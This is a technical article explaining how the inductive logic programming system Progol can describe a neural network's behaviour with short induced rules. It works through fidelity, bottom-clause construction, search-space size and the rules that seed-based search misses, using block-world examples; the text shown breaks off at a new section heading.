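# Describing neural network behaviour with short induced rules: what Progol-style search can and cannot recover

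## What does it mean to describe a neural network by induced rules?

A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Anyone who has the network can run it on an input to get the output, but a person can learn almost nothing by reading the parameters. One way to get a readable description is to work only from the network's inputs and outputs. An investigator chooses a set of inputs, runs the network on each and records the outputs. A second program, called a rule learner, then searches for a short list of if-then rules that gives the same outputs on those inputs.

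Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning in which a system takes examples and background knowledge and returns logical rules that account for the examples. The background knowledge consists of facts and definitions that fix the vocabulary of the rules. Progol, which the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton published in 1995, is a classic ILP system. It builds candidate rules from one example at a time and keeps a rule only if it is shorter than the examples it replaces. The examples can come from any source, including a chemist's measurements or a neural network's outputs.

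### A network that judges block scenes

Suppose a network looks at pictures of coloured blocks and accepts some scenes and rejects others. An investigator shows it five.

| Scene | What it contains | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | a red block on a blue block | accept |
| s2 | a blue block on a red block | reject |
| s3 | a red block on a green block | reject |
| s4 | a red block and a blue block side by side | reject |
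| s5 | a green block on a red block, which is on a blue block | accept |

The accepted scenes become positive examples, accept(s1) and accept(s5), and the rejected ones become negative examples. An expression like accept(s1) is an atom, a predicate applied to arguments.

The background knowledge describes the scenes with three predicates: has(Scene,Block), colour(Block,Colour) and on(Block,Block), where on(A,B) means that A rests directly on B. If the blocks in s1 are a1 and b1, the facts for that scene are has(s1,a1), has(s1,b1), colour(a1,red), colour(b1,blue) and on(a1,b1). ILP systems usually count anything absent from the list as false. The network received pixels, but somebody has to supply the rule learner with these facts, in a vocabulary that a person chose.

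Here is a rule that fits all five outputs, R1:

accept(S) ← has(S,A), colour(A,red), on(A,B), colour(B,blue)

In words, the network accepts a scene S if S has a block A, A is red, A rests on a block B, and B is blue. Capital letters are variables, so the rule applies to any scene and any blocks that fit. The atom to the left of the arrow is the head, and the conditions on the right, all of which must hold, are the body. A rule of this form is a definite clause. A literal is an atom or its negation, and a rule's length is the number of literals it contains, so R1 has length five.

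The coverage of a rule is the set of examples that it implies, given the background knowledge. R1 covers s1 because substituting s1 for S, a1 for A and b1 for B turns every condition into a listed fact. It also covers s5, through the middle and bottom blocks. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) calls a rule complete if it covers every positive example and consistent if it covers no negative one. R1 is both. Shortening R1 to accept(S) ← has(S,A), colour(A,red) keeps it complete but makes it cover all five scenes, three of them wrongly. Adding the condition on(C,A) to R1, which requires something to rest on the red block, keeps it consistent but loses s1. Much of rule learning consists of moving between rules that are too general and rules that are too specific. If the network also accepted every scene with a yellow block, no single definite clause in this vocabulary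 would be enough, and the description would need a second rule alongside R1. A rule set covers every example that at least one of its rules covers.

R1 also shows why one might want ILP here rather than a simpler rule learner. It refers to some pair of blocks in a scene of any size, whereas a learner that works on a table with fixed columns would need a column for every pair of positions where a red block might sit on a blue one. Yet most work on extracting rules from networks has used the simpler kind. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) surveyed 132 extraction methods in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* and found that the vast majority produce rules whose conditions each concern a single input feature, with no relations between objects.

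### Fidelity and accuracy

The fidelity of a rule set is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network. Accuracy, for either the rule set or the network, is the share of inputs on which its output is correct for the task. An input on which the rule set and the network give different outputs is an exception, regardless of which output is correct.

Fidelity and accuracy differ when the network makes mistakes. Suppose the block network's designers wanted it to accept a red block on a blue *or* a green one, but the training pictures contained too few green blocks for it to learn this, so it computes R1. R1 then describes the network perfectly, with fidelity 1, even though it gets scenes like s3 wrong. A rule set that accepted s3 would be more accurate but would misdescribe the network.

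Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, used a genetic algorithm to evolve rule sets, scoring each candidate by its agreement with a small trained network rather than with the true labels. In one experiment, they trained the network to diagnose breast cancer from the middle 80% of a dataset and held back the cases with extreme measurements. On unseen cases from the middle, the network's accuracy was 1.000 and the rules' was 0.947. On the extreme cases, the network's accuracy fell to 0.759 and the rules' to 0.909.

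Because there are only two possible diagnoses, these numbers limit the possible values of fidelity. In the middle of the data the network makes no errors, so every error of the rules is a disagreement and fidelity is 0.947. On the extreme cases the rules are right 15 percentage points more often than the network, so they disagree with it on at least 15% of cases. Fidelity there is between 0.67 and 0.85.

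Kodavanti and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that the rules have captured general principles in the data. The rules may well be the better diagnostic tool, but being more accurate than the network makes them a worse description of it. The network errs on 24.1% of the extreme cases and the rules on only 9.1%, so someone who used the rules to learn where the network goes wrong would miss more than three in five of its errors.

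Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Instead of using the original data, the same researchers drew random inputs from within the range of each feature, had the network label them, and evolved rules from those labels. On a heart disease dataset, again with the 80% split, the accuracy of the resulting rules on ordinary cases dropped from 0.900 to 0.835. The researchers attribute this to random inputs often landing where the network had seen little training data and its decision boundaries are poor, so that the rules use their few conditions to match it there. Matching the network on impossible patients doesn't help someone auditing it for ordinary ones, but it might help someone looking for odd behaviour.

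If every queried scene in the block world contains exactly two blocks, R1 and the rule "accept a red block on a blue block when nothing else is in the scene" both have perfect fidelity on the queries. Distinguishing them requires a scene like s5.

### Global and local summaries

A global summary covers all the inputs the network is meant to handle. A local one covers a single input and its near neighbours. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, applied an ILP system called ILASP to networks that predict which recipes a person prefers, and they state the distinction formally. Let f be the network, T a candidate rule set from some class of rule sets, and A a region of the input space. Let L(T,f,A) measure how badly T matches f on A, and let Ω(T) measure the complexity of T, for instance its number of rules. Then T approximates f on A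 if

L(T,f,A) ≤ inf L(T′,f,A) + ε,

where the infimum runs over every T′ in the class and ε is a small tolerance. T is an explanation of f on A if, in addition, Ω(T) ≤ κ for some chosen limit κ. For a global explanation A is the whole region relevant to the task. For a local one it is a ball of radius r around one input.

The definition compares T only with other rule sets in the same class, so the least bad one still counts as an approximation even if they all match the network badly. Fossemò and colleagues ask for high fidelity only in their informal wording, so anyone who uses the formal definition should also report the fidelity.

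Local summaries are much easier to get right than global ones, but they are easy to misread as global. For example, the neighbours of scene s1 could be the scenes made by repainting its top block. The network accepts the red version and rejects all the others. The rule "accept if there is a red block" has perfect fidelity within that neighbourhood, but it is wrong on three of the other four scenes. Progol's rules are naturally global, since a rule with variables applies to every scene that satisfies its body, though one could also run Progol on a neighbourhood.

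### Working from outside the network

The methods described so far use only a network's inputs and outputs. The rule-extraction literature calls these methods "pedagogical" and calls those that read the network's weights and activations "decompositional". *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes the usual decompositional approach, which extracts rules for each hidden and output unit, then chains them into rules from input to output. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), a recent decompositional method, builds predicates from hidden activations and must then link them to input features that a person can recognise. Its test cases include a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained to classify the sentiment of text.

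Mixed designs also exist. *HyDI* (2026) describes related work that finds human concepts in the intermediate output of an image network, then uses an ILP system to explain the network's predictions in terms of those concepts. For the block network, facts like colour(a1,red) would come from the network's own layers instead of from a person.

Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, object that methods based on inputs and outputs neglect the structure of the network. This does limit what such methods can show, because two networks that give identical outputs get identical rules, even if one detects stacked blocks and the other has memorised a large set of pictures. R1 is a claim about what the network does, not how it does it. However, investigators can apply the method to any model they can query, even if its weights are secret.

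*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) raises a different objection, that any rules extracted after training have an "irreducible fidelity gap", and proposes networks whose units are logical formulas from the start. The objection seems too strong in general. If a network computes R1 exactly, then R1 has no gap. Any network also has an exact rule set over a finite set of inputs, which is a list of the inputs it accepts. A gap can become unavoidable when the rules must be short.

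### Where Progol comes from

Inductive logic programming (ILP) grew out of work in the 1970s and 1980s on learning in logic. According to Cropper and Dumančić, Gordon Plotkin's 1971 work on when one clause is more general than another influenced nearly everything after it, and Ehud Shapiro showed in 1983 how to induce programs in the logic language Prolog. Muggleton founded the field in 1991, and Muggleton and De Raedt (1994) place it at the intersection of inductive learning and logic programming. Some early systems, such as Ross Quinlan's FOIL, began with an overly general rule and added conditions, while others began with very specific rules and generalised them. Muggleton's *Inverse Entailment and Progol* (1995) combined the two directions. Progol constructs the most specific rule that accounts for one example, then searches from general to specific among the rules that generalise it.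 Several researchers have used Aleph, a later system that also combines the two directions, to approximate black-box models.

Rule extraction from networks has a separate history of about the same length. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first method to 1988 and find a burst of papers in the 1990s, followed by a decline and then a revival as interpretability became a concern again. The closest ancestor of the approach described here is TREPAN, by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, which according to *CORTEX* (2025) treated extraction as a learning problem and grew a decision tree by querying the network. *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, covers 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025. Of these, 79 extract symbolic descriptions from trained networks, and rule sets and decision trees are still the dominant form of explanation. The review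 describes extraction as having plateaued, with 37 studies in 2020–2022 and 35 in 2023–2025. Since the second period ends in June, the yearly rate has not really fallen, but extraction's share of the studies fell from 37% to 24% as researchers turned to networks with symbolic parts built in.

### Three conditions for success

For Progol to describe a network well, a short rule set must match the network, lie in the space that Progol searches, and score higher than the alternatives. According to Imperial College London's *Progol* page, the program provably returns a solution with the highest score in the space, so the thoroughness of the search is not a further condition, at least for a single search.

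Whether a short rule set exists depends on the network and the vocabulary, not on the learner. If the block network had memorised a thousand accepted scenes with nothing in common, the only faithful rule set would be about as long as the list of scenes. Faithful rule sets for real networks will often be longer than R1 but shorter than such a list. Stan and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off across the extraction literature, where compact rule sets miss edge cases and larger ones become unreadable.

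The search space may not include the rule that the network computes. Suppose the network computes R1 exactly but the user forgot to supply the predicate `on`. The best rule the learner can then find is that a scene contains a red block and a blue block, which wrongly covers s2 and s4. Users of Progol also restrict the space through mode declarations, which specify the predicates a rule may use and how their arguments may be filled. Progol restricts it further by considering only generalisations of the bottom clause, the most specific rule it builds from its chosen example.

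The score is compression, roughly how much shorter the description becomes when a rule replaces the examples it covers. On a simple count, R1 gives no compression in the table above, because it has five literals and replaces only two examples of one literal each. If it covered two hundred accepted scenes, it would compress them well. But if the red block sat on a blue one in nearly all the queried scenes that had a red block, the three-literal rule "accept if there is a red block" might score even higher, despite a handful of exceptions.

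## How does Progol turn one example into a space of candidate rules?

Progol has to generate candidate rules before it can score them. Even the small vocabulary of the block world allows infinitely many rules, because a rule's body can mention any number of blocks. Progol narrows the choice by taking one accepted scene, the seed example, and considering only rules that cover it. It finds these rules by applying the definition of coverage in reverse, starting from the scene and working out which rules would cover it.

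### Inverse entailment

Write B for the background knowledge, E for the seed example and H for a hypothesis made of a single rule. H covers E if B and H together imply E:

B ∧ H ⊨ E

The symbol ⊨ means that the right side is true whenever everything on the left is. So B, H and "not E" can never all be true at once, and if B and "not E" are true, H must be false:

B ∧ ¬E ⊨ ¬H

Muggleton calls this reversal inverse entailment. The left side now contains only B and E, which Progol has before the search begins, so Progol can work out what follows from them and use the result to limit H.

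Suppose the network also accepts a scene s6, in which a red block a rests on a blue block b and a green block c stands on the floor. If the network had rejected s6, R1 would be false, because s6 contains a red block on a blue one. The facts that would make s6 a counterexample are has(s6,a), colour(a,red), on(a,b) and colour(b,blue), which are R1's four conditions with constants in place of the variables. Rejecting s6 would also make any other rule that covers it false, so the conditions of every such rule must match facts that follow from B and ¬E.

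Now put all of those facts, along with ¬accept(s6), into one long conjunction and call it ¬⊥. Then

B ∧ ¬E ⊨ ¬⊥ ⊨ ¬H

and reversing the last step gives H ⊨ ⊥. The symbol ⊥ stands for a rule. "Head if body" means the same as "head or not body", so negating the conjunction produces a rule with accept(s6) as its head and all the collected facts as its body. Replacing the names of the scene and the blocks with variables gives the bottom clause.

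The collected facts include derived ones as well as those the user listed. In one of Muggleton's examples, the background has two rules, that dogs are pets and that pets are animals, and the example to explain is nice(X) ← dog(X). The bottom clause is nice(X) ← dog(X), pet(X), anim(X), so Progol can consider the rule that all pets are nice.

### Mode declarations

Collecting literally every fact would not work. The background knowledge also describes scenes s1 to s5, and the bottom clause would fill up with blocks that have nothing to do with s6. If the background included arithmetic, infinitely many facts would follow from it. Progol therefore collects only what the user's mode declarations allow. For the block world they could be:

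- modeh(1, accept(+scene))
- modeb(\*, has(+scene, −block))
- modeb(\*, on(+block, −block))
- modeb(1, colour(+block, #colour))

A modeh declaration describes the head of a rule and a modeb declaration describes a literal that may appear in the body. The words scene, block and colour are types. A plus sign marks an input argument, which must be a variable that already appears in the rule, either as an input of the head or as an output of an earlier body literal. A minus sign marks an output argument, which may introduce a new variable. A hash sign marks a constant. If the user had written −colour instead of #colour, every colour in the bottom clause would be a variable and no rule could contain the constant red.

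The number at the front is the recall, the maximum number of answers that Progol takes from one query. A star means no limit. Cropper and Dumančić suggest a recall of two for a parent relation and four for a grandparent relation, since nobody has more. If the recall is too low, Progol can miss the correct rule. Fonseca, Camacho and colleagues (2001), in *Compile the hypothesis space*, work through a standard exercise in which the learner must explain why some trains travel east. The seed train has four cars, but the recall for has_car is two, so only the first two cars get into the bottom clause. The rule that separates the trains is that an eastbound train has a short, closed car. The seed train's only such car is listed second, and if it had been third, the search from this seed could not have found the rule.

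Choosing modes requires knowledge of the data. Cropper and Dumančić warn that weak modes (unlimited recall, a single type, no inputs or outputs) quickly make the search intractable.

The user also sets a maximum depth for variables in the bottom clause. A variable in the head has depth 0, and a variable introduced in the body is one level deeper than the inputs that lead to it. In R1, S has depth 0, A has depth 1 and B has depth 2. Progol's default maximum is 3.

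### Building the bottom clause by hand

Muggleton's procedure for building the bottom clause, Algorithm 40 in his paper, starts by matching accept(s6) against the head declaration. Progol replaces s6 with the variable S and records s6 as a possible input. It then works in rounds, up to the depth limit. In each round, it fills the inputs of every modeb declaration with every recorded term of the right type and runs the results as queries on the background knowledge, limiting the proof length so that each query ends. Each answer becomes a literal of the bottom clause, and each output becomes a possible input for the next round. Progol always gives the same term the same variable, so block a becomes A wherever it occurs.

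| Round | Queries | Literals added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | has(s6,X) | has(S,A), has(S,B), has(S,C) |
| 2 | on(a,X), on(b,X), on(c,X) | on(A,B) |
| 2 | colour(a,X), colour(b,X), colour(c,X) | colour(A,red), colour(B,blue), colour(C,green) |
| 3 | the same queries again | none |

In the first round Progol has no block to use as an input, so it can only query `has`. The second round uses the three blocks it has found. Nothing rests on anything except a on b, and the third round finds no new terms. The bottom clause is:

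accept(S) ← has(S,A), has(S,B), has(S,C), on(A,B), colour(A,red), colour(B,blue), colour(C,green)

Dropping body literals makes the rule more general. With seven literals to keep or drop, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible bodies. The one that keeps has(S,A), on(A,B), colour(A,red) and colour(B,blue) is R1 with its conditions in a different order. Many of the others break the mode declarations. For instance, the body colour(C,green) alone has an input C that nothing introduces. Removing the bodies that break the declarations leaves 51.

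The 51 candidate rules also include "accept if there is a green block". There is no reason in s6 to prefer R1 to this rule, and Progol chooses between them by compression score.

### Subsumption and the lattice

The condition H ⊨ ⊥ concerns implication, which is hard to search directly, so Progol uses a simpler relation called subsumption. Subsumption treats a clause as a set of literals. Clause C subsumes clause D if some substitution θ for C's variables makes Cθ a subset of D. If C subsumes D, then C implies D. C can also imply D without subsuming it when C is recursive, meaning that it can be applied to its own conclusions. For example, "X+1 is a natural number if X is" implies "X+2 is a natural number if X is" but does not subsume it. The two relations agree for non-recursive rules such as R1.

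Every subset of the bottom clause subsumes it, but so do some rules that are not subsets. Here is one:

accept(S) ← has(S,A), has(S,B), on(A,D), colour(A,red), colour(B,blue)

This rule covers any scene that contains a blue block and a red block resting on something. Substituting B for D gives a subset of the bottom clause. The rule covers s6, but unlike R1, it would also cover a scene with a red block on a green one and a blue block off to the side.

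Subsumption orders the candidates from general to specific. The empty clause, written □, is at the top; it has no literals and subsumes everything. The bottom clause is at the other end, and Progol searches the rules in between. *Inverting Entailment and Progol* (Muggleton, 2018) contrasts this "finite interval" with the "infinite descent" of systems such as FOIL, which could keep adding conditions forever. Every rule in Progol's interval that has a head covers the seed, so Progol spends no time on rules that don't.

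An ordered set is a lattice if any two members have a closest common generalisation and a closest common specialisation. For example, two rules from the bottom clause above are "a red block rests on something" and "something rests on a blue block". Their closest common generalisation is "something rests on something", and their closest common specialisation is R1.

This only works if the `on` literal in one rule counts as the counterpart of the `on` literal in the other. Tamaddoni-Nezhad and Muggleton (2009), in *The lattice structure and refinement operators for the hypothesis space*, showed that Progol's candidates do not form a lattice under ordinary subsumption, but do if each literal is matched to the bottom-clause literal it came from. The matching also makes rules much faster to compare. Deciding whether one clause subsumes another is NP-complete in general, but takes polynomial time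 with the matching. The closest common generalisation of two rules then has at most as many literals as the shorter rule, whereas under ordinary subsumption it can have as many as the product of the two lengths.

### Walking through the bottom clause

Progol moves down from the top with a refinement operator, a procedure that takes a clause and returns more specific ones. The operator keeps track of the clause so far, C, a position k in the bottom clause, and a substitution θ that links C's variables to those of the bottom clause. At each position it can skip the literal there or add a version of it to C. Muggleton's 1995 definition lets it add several versions of one literal before moving on, but according to Tamaddoni-Nezhad and Muggleton, the program moves on after adding one.

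To reach R1, Progol takes the head and has(S,A), skips has(S,B) and has(S,C), takes on(A,B), colour(A,red) and colour(B,blue), and skips colour(C,green). Only one series of choices leads to each subset, so Progol never builds it twice. FOIL can reach the same rule by adding its conditions in different orders.

The fixed order can force Progol to include an extra condition in a rule. If the user had declared `colour` before `on`, colour(B,blue) would come before on(A,B) in the bottom clause, and has(S,B) would have to introduce B. Progol could then find R1 only with has(S,B) added.

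The operator adds "a version" of a literal because it can also split variables. Algorithm 40 gives equal terms the same variable, even when they are equal by coincidence. When the operator reaches on(A,B) after taking has(S,B), it can reuse B as the output or introduce a new variable D. Introducing D leads to the rule with D above. An input can use any variable already linked to the right term but cannot introduce a new one. Splitting raises the number of legal bodies from 51 to 69, though a few are renamings of others, such as has(S,A) alone and has(S,B) alone.

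Muggleton counts the possible versions with a function s(n,m). Here n is the number of variables in C already linked to some variable of the bottom clause, and m is the number of places in the new literal where that variable occurs and may be split:

s(n,0) = 1

s(n,m) = n·s(n,m−1) + s(n+1,m−1) for m > 0

The first term covers reusing one of the n variables, and the second covers introducing a new one. For the output of on(A,B), n and m are both 1, which gives the two versions just described. If a literal q(U,U,U) has one input and two outputs, and C has one variable linked to U, there are s(1,2) = 5 versions. The function grows at least as fast as nᵐ, so handling predicates with many outputs that share a value takes a lot of computation.

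Splitting matters a great deal when the data are binary, as the inputs and outputs of many small networks are. Tamaddoni-Nezhad and Muggleton give the example of a half adder, a circuit that adds two bits and returns a sum and a carry. The rule to learn is:

add(A,B,C,D) ← xor(A,B,C), and(A,B,D)

The seed add(1,0,1,0) contains only two distinct values, so its bottom clause has only two variables and begins add(A,B,A,B). The correct rule needs four variables, so no subset of the bottom clause can express it. Using another seed doesn't help, because every value is 0 or 1. With splitting, the head alone has four versions, including add(A,B,C,D), and Progol finds the rule.

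Aleph, the later system, leaves splitting off by default. Its manual, from the University of Oxford, warns that turning it on can make the bottom clause "extremely large", because Aleph does all the splitting before the search instead of during it. With splitting on, Aleph finds the rule for the half adder, but its bottom clause has 101 literals, compared with nine in Progol's. Running Aleph with its default settings on a network with binary inputs may produce poor rules simply because splitting is off.

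### How large the space gets

Theorem 26 in Muggleton's 1995 paper gives a bound on the number of literals in the bottom clause:

|⊥ᵢ| ≤ (r · |M| · j⁺ · j⁻)^(i·j⁺)

Here i is the depth limit, r is the largest recall, |M| is the number of mode declarations, and j⁺ and j⁻ are the largest numbers of inputs and outputs in a body declaration. The scene in the block example has three blocks, so we take r as 3, and the bound is (3 · 4 · 1 · 1)³ = 1,728. The actual bottom clause has eight literals, counting the head.

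Raising recall or the number of declarations has a limited effect on the bound because they appear only in the base, whereas depth and the number of inputs appear in the exponent. Adding one predicate with two inputs, such as same_size(+block,+block), raises |M| to 5 and j⁺ to 2, which increases the bound to 30⁶, or 729 million.

When j⁺ is 2 or more, the worst case can be even larger than the formula. If Progol has N terms, it can form N² pairs of inputs, so each round can roughly square the number of terms. The exponent then doubles with each round, whereas in the formula it grows by a fixed amount. For example, with one starting term and a single background predicate that joins any two terms into a new one, the body has 1, 4, 25, 676 and 458,329 literals after the first five rounds, and about 2.1 × 10¹¹ after the sixth. The formula gives about 1.7 × 10⁷ for six rounds.

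Ordinary problems stay far below these sizes because most queries fail. Muggleton reports that with fewer than ten mode declarations, the bottom clause usually has fewer than 100 atoms. This requires that few facts be true of the seed, and with some vocabularies many are. For a row of 20 blocks, the predicate left_of alone would add 190 literals.

The number of candidate rules depends on the size of the bottom clause and on a limit on body length that the user must set. Muggleton's 2018 lecture gives figures for mutagenesis, where the learner predicts from a molecule's atoms and bonds whether it causes genetic mutations. With at most three atom or bond literals in the body, the language contains 3.5 × 10⁷ clauses. The bottom clauses average 26 atoms, and restricting the search to rules above one of them leaves 2.5 × 10³ clauses, about 14,000 times fewer.

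Simple counting gives nearly the same number. A clause of 26 atoms has 25 in its body, and 25 atoms have 2,626 subsets of size three or less. R1 has four conditions, and raising the limit to four would increase the number of subsets to 15,276. A limit of five would increase it to 68,406.

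## Which rules does starting from one example leave out?

Every rule in Progol's search covers the seed example, but the search misses some rules that also cover it. Some are missed because of the logic of the bottom clause, some because of the order in which Progol goes through the clause's literals, and some because of the user's settings. Starting from a different seed can recover only some of these rules.

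### Rules that must apply twice

Suppose a network looks at a row of identical marks and reports whether their number is odd. The background knowledge says that zero is even and that an even number follows every odd one:

even(0)

even(N+1) ← odd(N)

The network answers "odd" for three marks, so the seed is odd(3). A good description of the network is the rule H:

odd(N+1) ← even(N)

Suppose the background knowledge is that 0 is even and that the number after any odd number is even. The seed example is that 3 is odd, and the hypothesis H is that the number after any even number is odd. H covers the seed because 0 is even, so H makes 1 odd, the background knowledge makes 2 even, and H makes 3 odd. In 1997 the computer scientist Akihiro Yamamoto used these rules to show that inverse entailment misses some correct hypotheses.

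The background knowledge and the assumption that 3 is not odd imply only two relevant facts, even(0) and the assumption itself, so the bottom clause is odd(3) ← even(0). N in H would have to be 2 to match the head of this clause and 0 to match its body. H therefore does not subsume the bottom clause, and Progol never considers it.

The chain B ∧ ¬E ⊨ ¬⊥ ⊨ ¬H, which justified the bottom clause, can therefore fail at its second step. If 3 is not odd, H must have a counterexample, an even number followed by one that isn't odd. If 1 is not odd, the counterexample is 0. If 1 is odd, then 2 is even, and the counterexample is 2. The background knowledge doesn't determine whether 1 is odd, so neither counterexample follows from it or gets into the bottom clause.

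*Completing Inverse Entailment* (Muggleton, 1998) states Yamamoto's result that inverse entailment can find H if and only if H subsumes the example relative to the background knowledge, in Plotkin's sense. This means that a single use of H must be enough to derive the example. R1 meets this condition because it classifies each scene in one step. Inverse entailment can miss rules that use their own conclusions, either directly or through the background knowledge, as H does. Such rules matter most for networks that process sequences, because short descriptions of these networks are often recursive.

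A smaller seed solves the problem here. The bottom clause for odd(1) is odd(1) ← even(0), and H subsumes it with N = 0. Adding odd(1) to the background knowledge also works, because even(2) then follows from it and enters the bottom clause for odd(3).

Muggleton's own repair enlarges the bottom set, the set of literals that make up the bottom clause. It uses the one situation where nothing is true unless B requires it, rather than what holds in every situation where B is true and E is false. In that situation 0 is even, and no other number is even or odd. H is false there, since 0 is even and 1 is not odd. Any other rule that covers the seed also has a counterexample there. The enlarged set therefore includes every true atom as a possible condition and every false atom as a possible head. Among these are even(0) and odd(1), which are all that H needs. Muggleton proves that the revised method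 is complete for Horn theories, which consist of definite clauses and clauses without a head.

Muggleton had already used a narrower version of this idea in 1995. His method starts from the overly specific formula x! = (x−2)!·(x−1)·x, keeps the rule's conditions, and tries other heads made from the same variables. One of these heads leads to the usual formula, x! = (x−1)!·x.

The enlarged set also lets in rules that don't cover the seed. For instance, odd(5) ← even(0) fits the set but does not make 3 odd, so a learner has to check every candidate against the seed. The set can also be big. For definite clauses without function symbols (which excludes terms like N+1), Muggleton bounds its size by

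p(c+1)ᵏ

where p is the number of predicates, c the number of constants and k the largest number of arguments. With only scene s6 in the background knowledge, the block world has four predicates, seven constants and at most two arguments, so the bound is 4 · 8² = 256. The ordinary bottom clause has eight literals. With a thousand scenes of three blocks each, there are 4,003 constants and the bound is about 64 million.

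### Rules that the literal order hides

A bad literal order, which could force an extra condition into R1, can also hide a rule completely. In an example from Muggleton, with the variables renamed here, the rule to learn is

mult(M,N,P) ← dec(M,K), mult(K,N,Q), plus(Q,N,P)

which says that M × N = (M−1) × N + N. The background knowledge defines subtraction of one and addition, and it states that zero times anything is zero. The seed is 1 × 1 = 1. With A for 1 and B for 0, the relevant part of the bottom clause is

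mult(A,A,A) ← dec(A,B), plus(B,A,A), mult(B,A,B)

The published example has some arguments of the last two literals in a different order, but the rule requires the order used here.

After taking dec(M,K), the search reaches `plus`, which needs Q as an input, but `mult`, which would introduce Q, comes later. The only available variable with the value 0 is K, so the search can only add plus(K,N,P). The resulting rule is M × N = (M−1) + N, which holds for 1 × 1 but not for 2 × 2. The search cannot return to `plus` once it has passed it. If the user had declared `mult` before `plus`, Progol could have found the correct rule.

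A seed with larger numbers can also help. With 4 × 3 = 12, if the background knowledge includes 3 × 3 = 9, the number 9 first appears as the output of `mult`, so the `plus` literal that uses it as an input must come in a later round. With 1 × 1, zero was already available before `mult` produced it. Such coincidences are hard to avoid with binary data, as in the half adder.

Tamaddoni Nezhad (2013), in *Logic-based machine learning using a bounded hypothesis space*, says that Progol's search covers only part of the subsumption order and leaves out some steps between rules. GA-Progol, one alternative in the thesis, replaces this search with a genetic algorithm. It represents a rule partly as a bit string marking which literals of the bottom clause the rule keeps.

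### Rules outside the user's limits

With a depth limit of one, the bottom clause for s6 is:

accept(S) ← has(S,A), has(S,B), has(S,C)

After the first round, the only rules more general than the bottom clause are "accept everything" and versions of "accept if there is a block". R1 also needs the `on` and `colour` literals from the second round. Progol's default depth limit allows these literals, so the limit is a problem only if the user lowers it or the network's rule involves longer chains.

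The limit on body length is more dangerous because R1 has four conditions and a limit of three looks reasonable. Under that limit, Progol could return "accept if something rests on a blue block", which fits scenes s1 to s6. The network would reject a green block on a blue one, but none of the six scenes tests this. If the investigator adds such a scene, s7, no rule with three conditions separates the accepted scenes from the rejected ones.

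Muggleton proved only that Progol finds the highest-scoring rule among the consistent rules that its operator can reach within the length limit. If none of these has positive compression, Progol reports "no compression". An investigator who sees that message might conclude that no short rule describes the network's behaviour, when the limit was just one condition too low.

Raising the limits doesn't help if the vocabulary can't express the network's rule. Suppose a network accepts exactly those scenes that contain no yellow block. If we add a yellow block to the floor beside the others in an accepted scene, the network rejects the new scene. But the change only adds facts, so any definite clause over `has`, `on` and `colour` that covered the original scene also covers the new one. No set of such clauses can therefore match the network on both scenes, regardless of their length or the seed.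 The same argument applies to a network that accepts scenes with more red blocks than blue ones, since adding enough blue blocks makes it reject a scene it had accepted.

The user can get around this by supplying more predicates. Progol includes a full Prolog interpreter, so the background knowledge can define no_yellow(S) as true when a search for a yellow block in S fails. For the second network, the user could define a predicate that counts the blocks of a given colour, which allows this rule:

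accept(S) ← count(S,red,N), count(S,blue,M), greater(N,M)

However, a user who thinks of defining no_yellow has already guessed most of the answer.

Letting the learner negate the original predicates is not enough. The conditions has(S,A), not colour(A,yellow) mean that some block is not yellow, which is much weaker than saying that no block is. To say the latter, a learner can define a new predicate that means "there is a yellow block" and then negate it. Cerna and Cropper (2024), in *Generalisation through Negation and Predicate Invention*, built a system called NOPI that invents such predicates by itself. They tested it on Zendo, a game in which players try to guess a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured pieces. For the rule that all pieces are red, NOPI learned:

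accept(S) ← scene(S), not inv1(S)

inv1(S) ← piece(S,A), not red(A)

NOPI invented the predicate inv1, which means that some piece is not red. On six Zendo tasks, NOPI was 100% accurate, while Aleph, which like Progol searches from a bottom clause, scored between 21% and 67%. Cerna and Cropper ran Aleph with its default settings and say the comparison is only indicative. They also chose tasks where negation should help. On tasks that didn't need negation, NOPI did worse than Popper, the system it extends, because its search space was much larger.

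### When the seed is an exception

Suppose the block network follows R1 but also accepts s8, a single yellow block on the floor, because of some quirk of its training. If Progol takes s8 as the seed, the bottom clause is:

accept(S) ← has(S,A), colour(A,yellow)

The three candidates are "accept everything", "accept if there is a block", and "accept if there is a yellow block". R1 is not among them because it doesn't cover s8. When Progol starts from an exception, it has to look for a rule that covers that exception.

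Often this wastes only one search. If the network rejects other scenes with yellow blocks, all three candidates are inconsistent and Progol moves on to the next seed. It can then find R1 from s1, leaving s8 as a lone exception.

A bad seed does more harm if the queries don't expose the wrong rule. Suppose the investigator queried forty other scenes with a yellow block, and each also happened to contain a red block on a blue one. The network accepts all forty. Starting from s8, Progol finds the rule "accept if there is a yellow block", which covers 41 accepted scenes and no rejected ones. It adds the rule and removes all 41 scenes from the examples. Later seeds may still lead to R1, but the yellow rule stays in the description.

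Muggleton's Progol takes seeds in the order they appear in the source file, so the result can depend on how the user sorted the examples. If s1 had come first and led to R1, Progol would have removed the forty yellow scenes along with the others that R1 covers. Only s8 would have been left to support the yellow rule, and one example is too few for compression. Shuffling the file and running Progol several times is an easy way to check for this problem.

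Starting from another seed can recover a missed rule if the network accepts that seed, the rule covers it, and its bottom clause contains the rule's conditions in a usable order. For R1, almost any scene with a red block on a blue one works. No seed can supply a predicate missing from the vocabulary, because every bottom clause uses the same vocabulary. A different seed also can't produce a short rule for s8 if the quirk affects no other input.

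Changing the seed also fails when the exception is a rejection. Suppose the network rejects one scene that has a red block on a blue one. That scene is a negative example, so Progol never uses it as a seed for `accept`, but R1 covers it and is therefore inconsistent whichever seed Progol starts from. Progol's 1995 algorithm accepts only consistent rules, so it cannot return R1 unless the user allows some errors.

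### Learners without a seed

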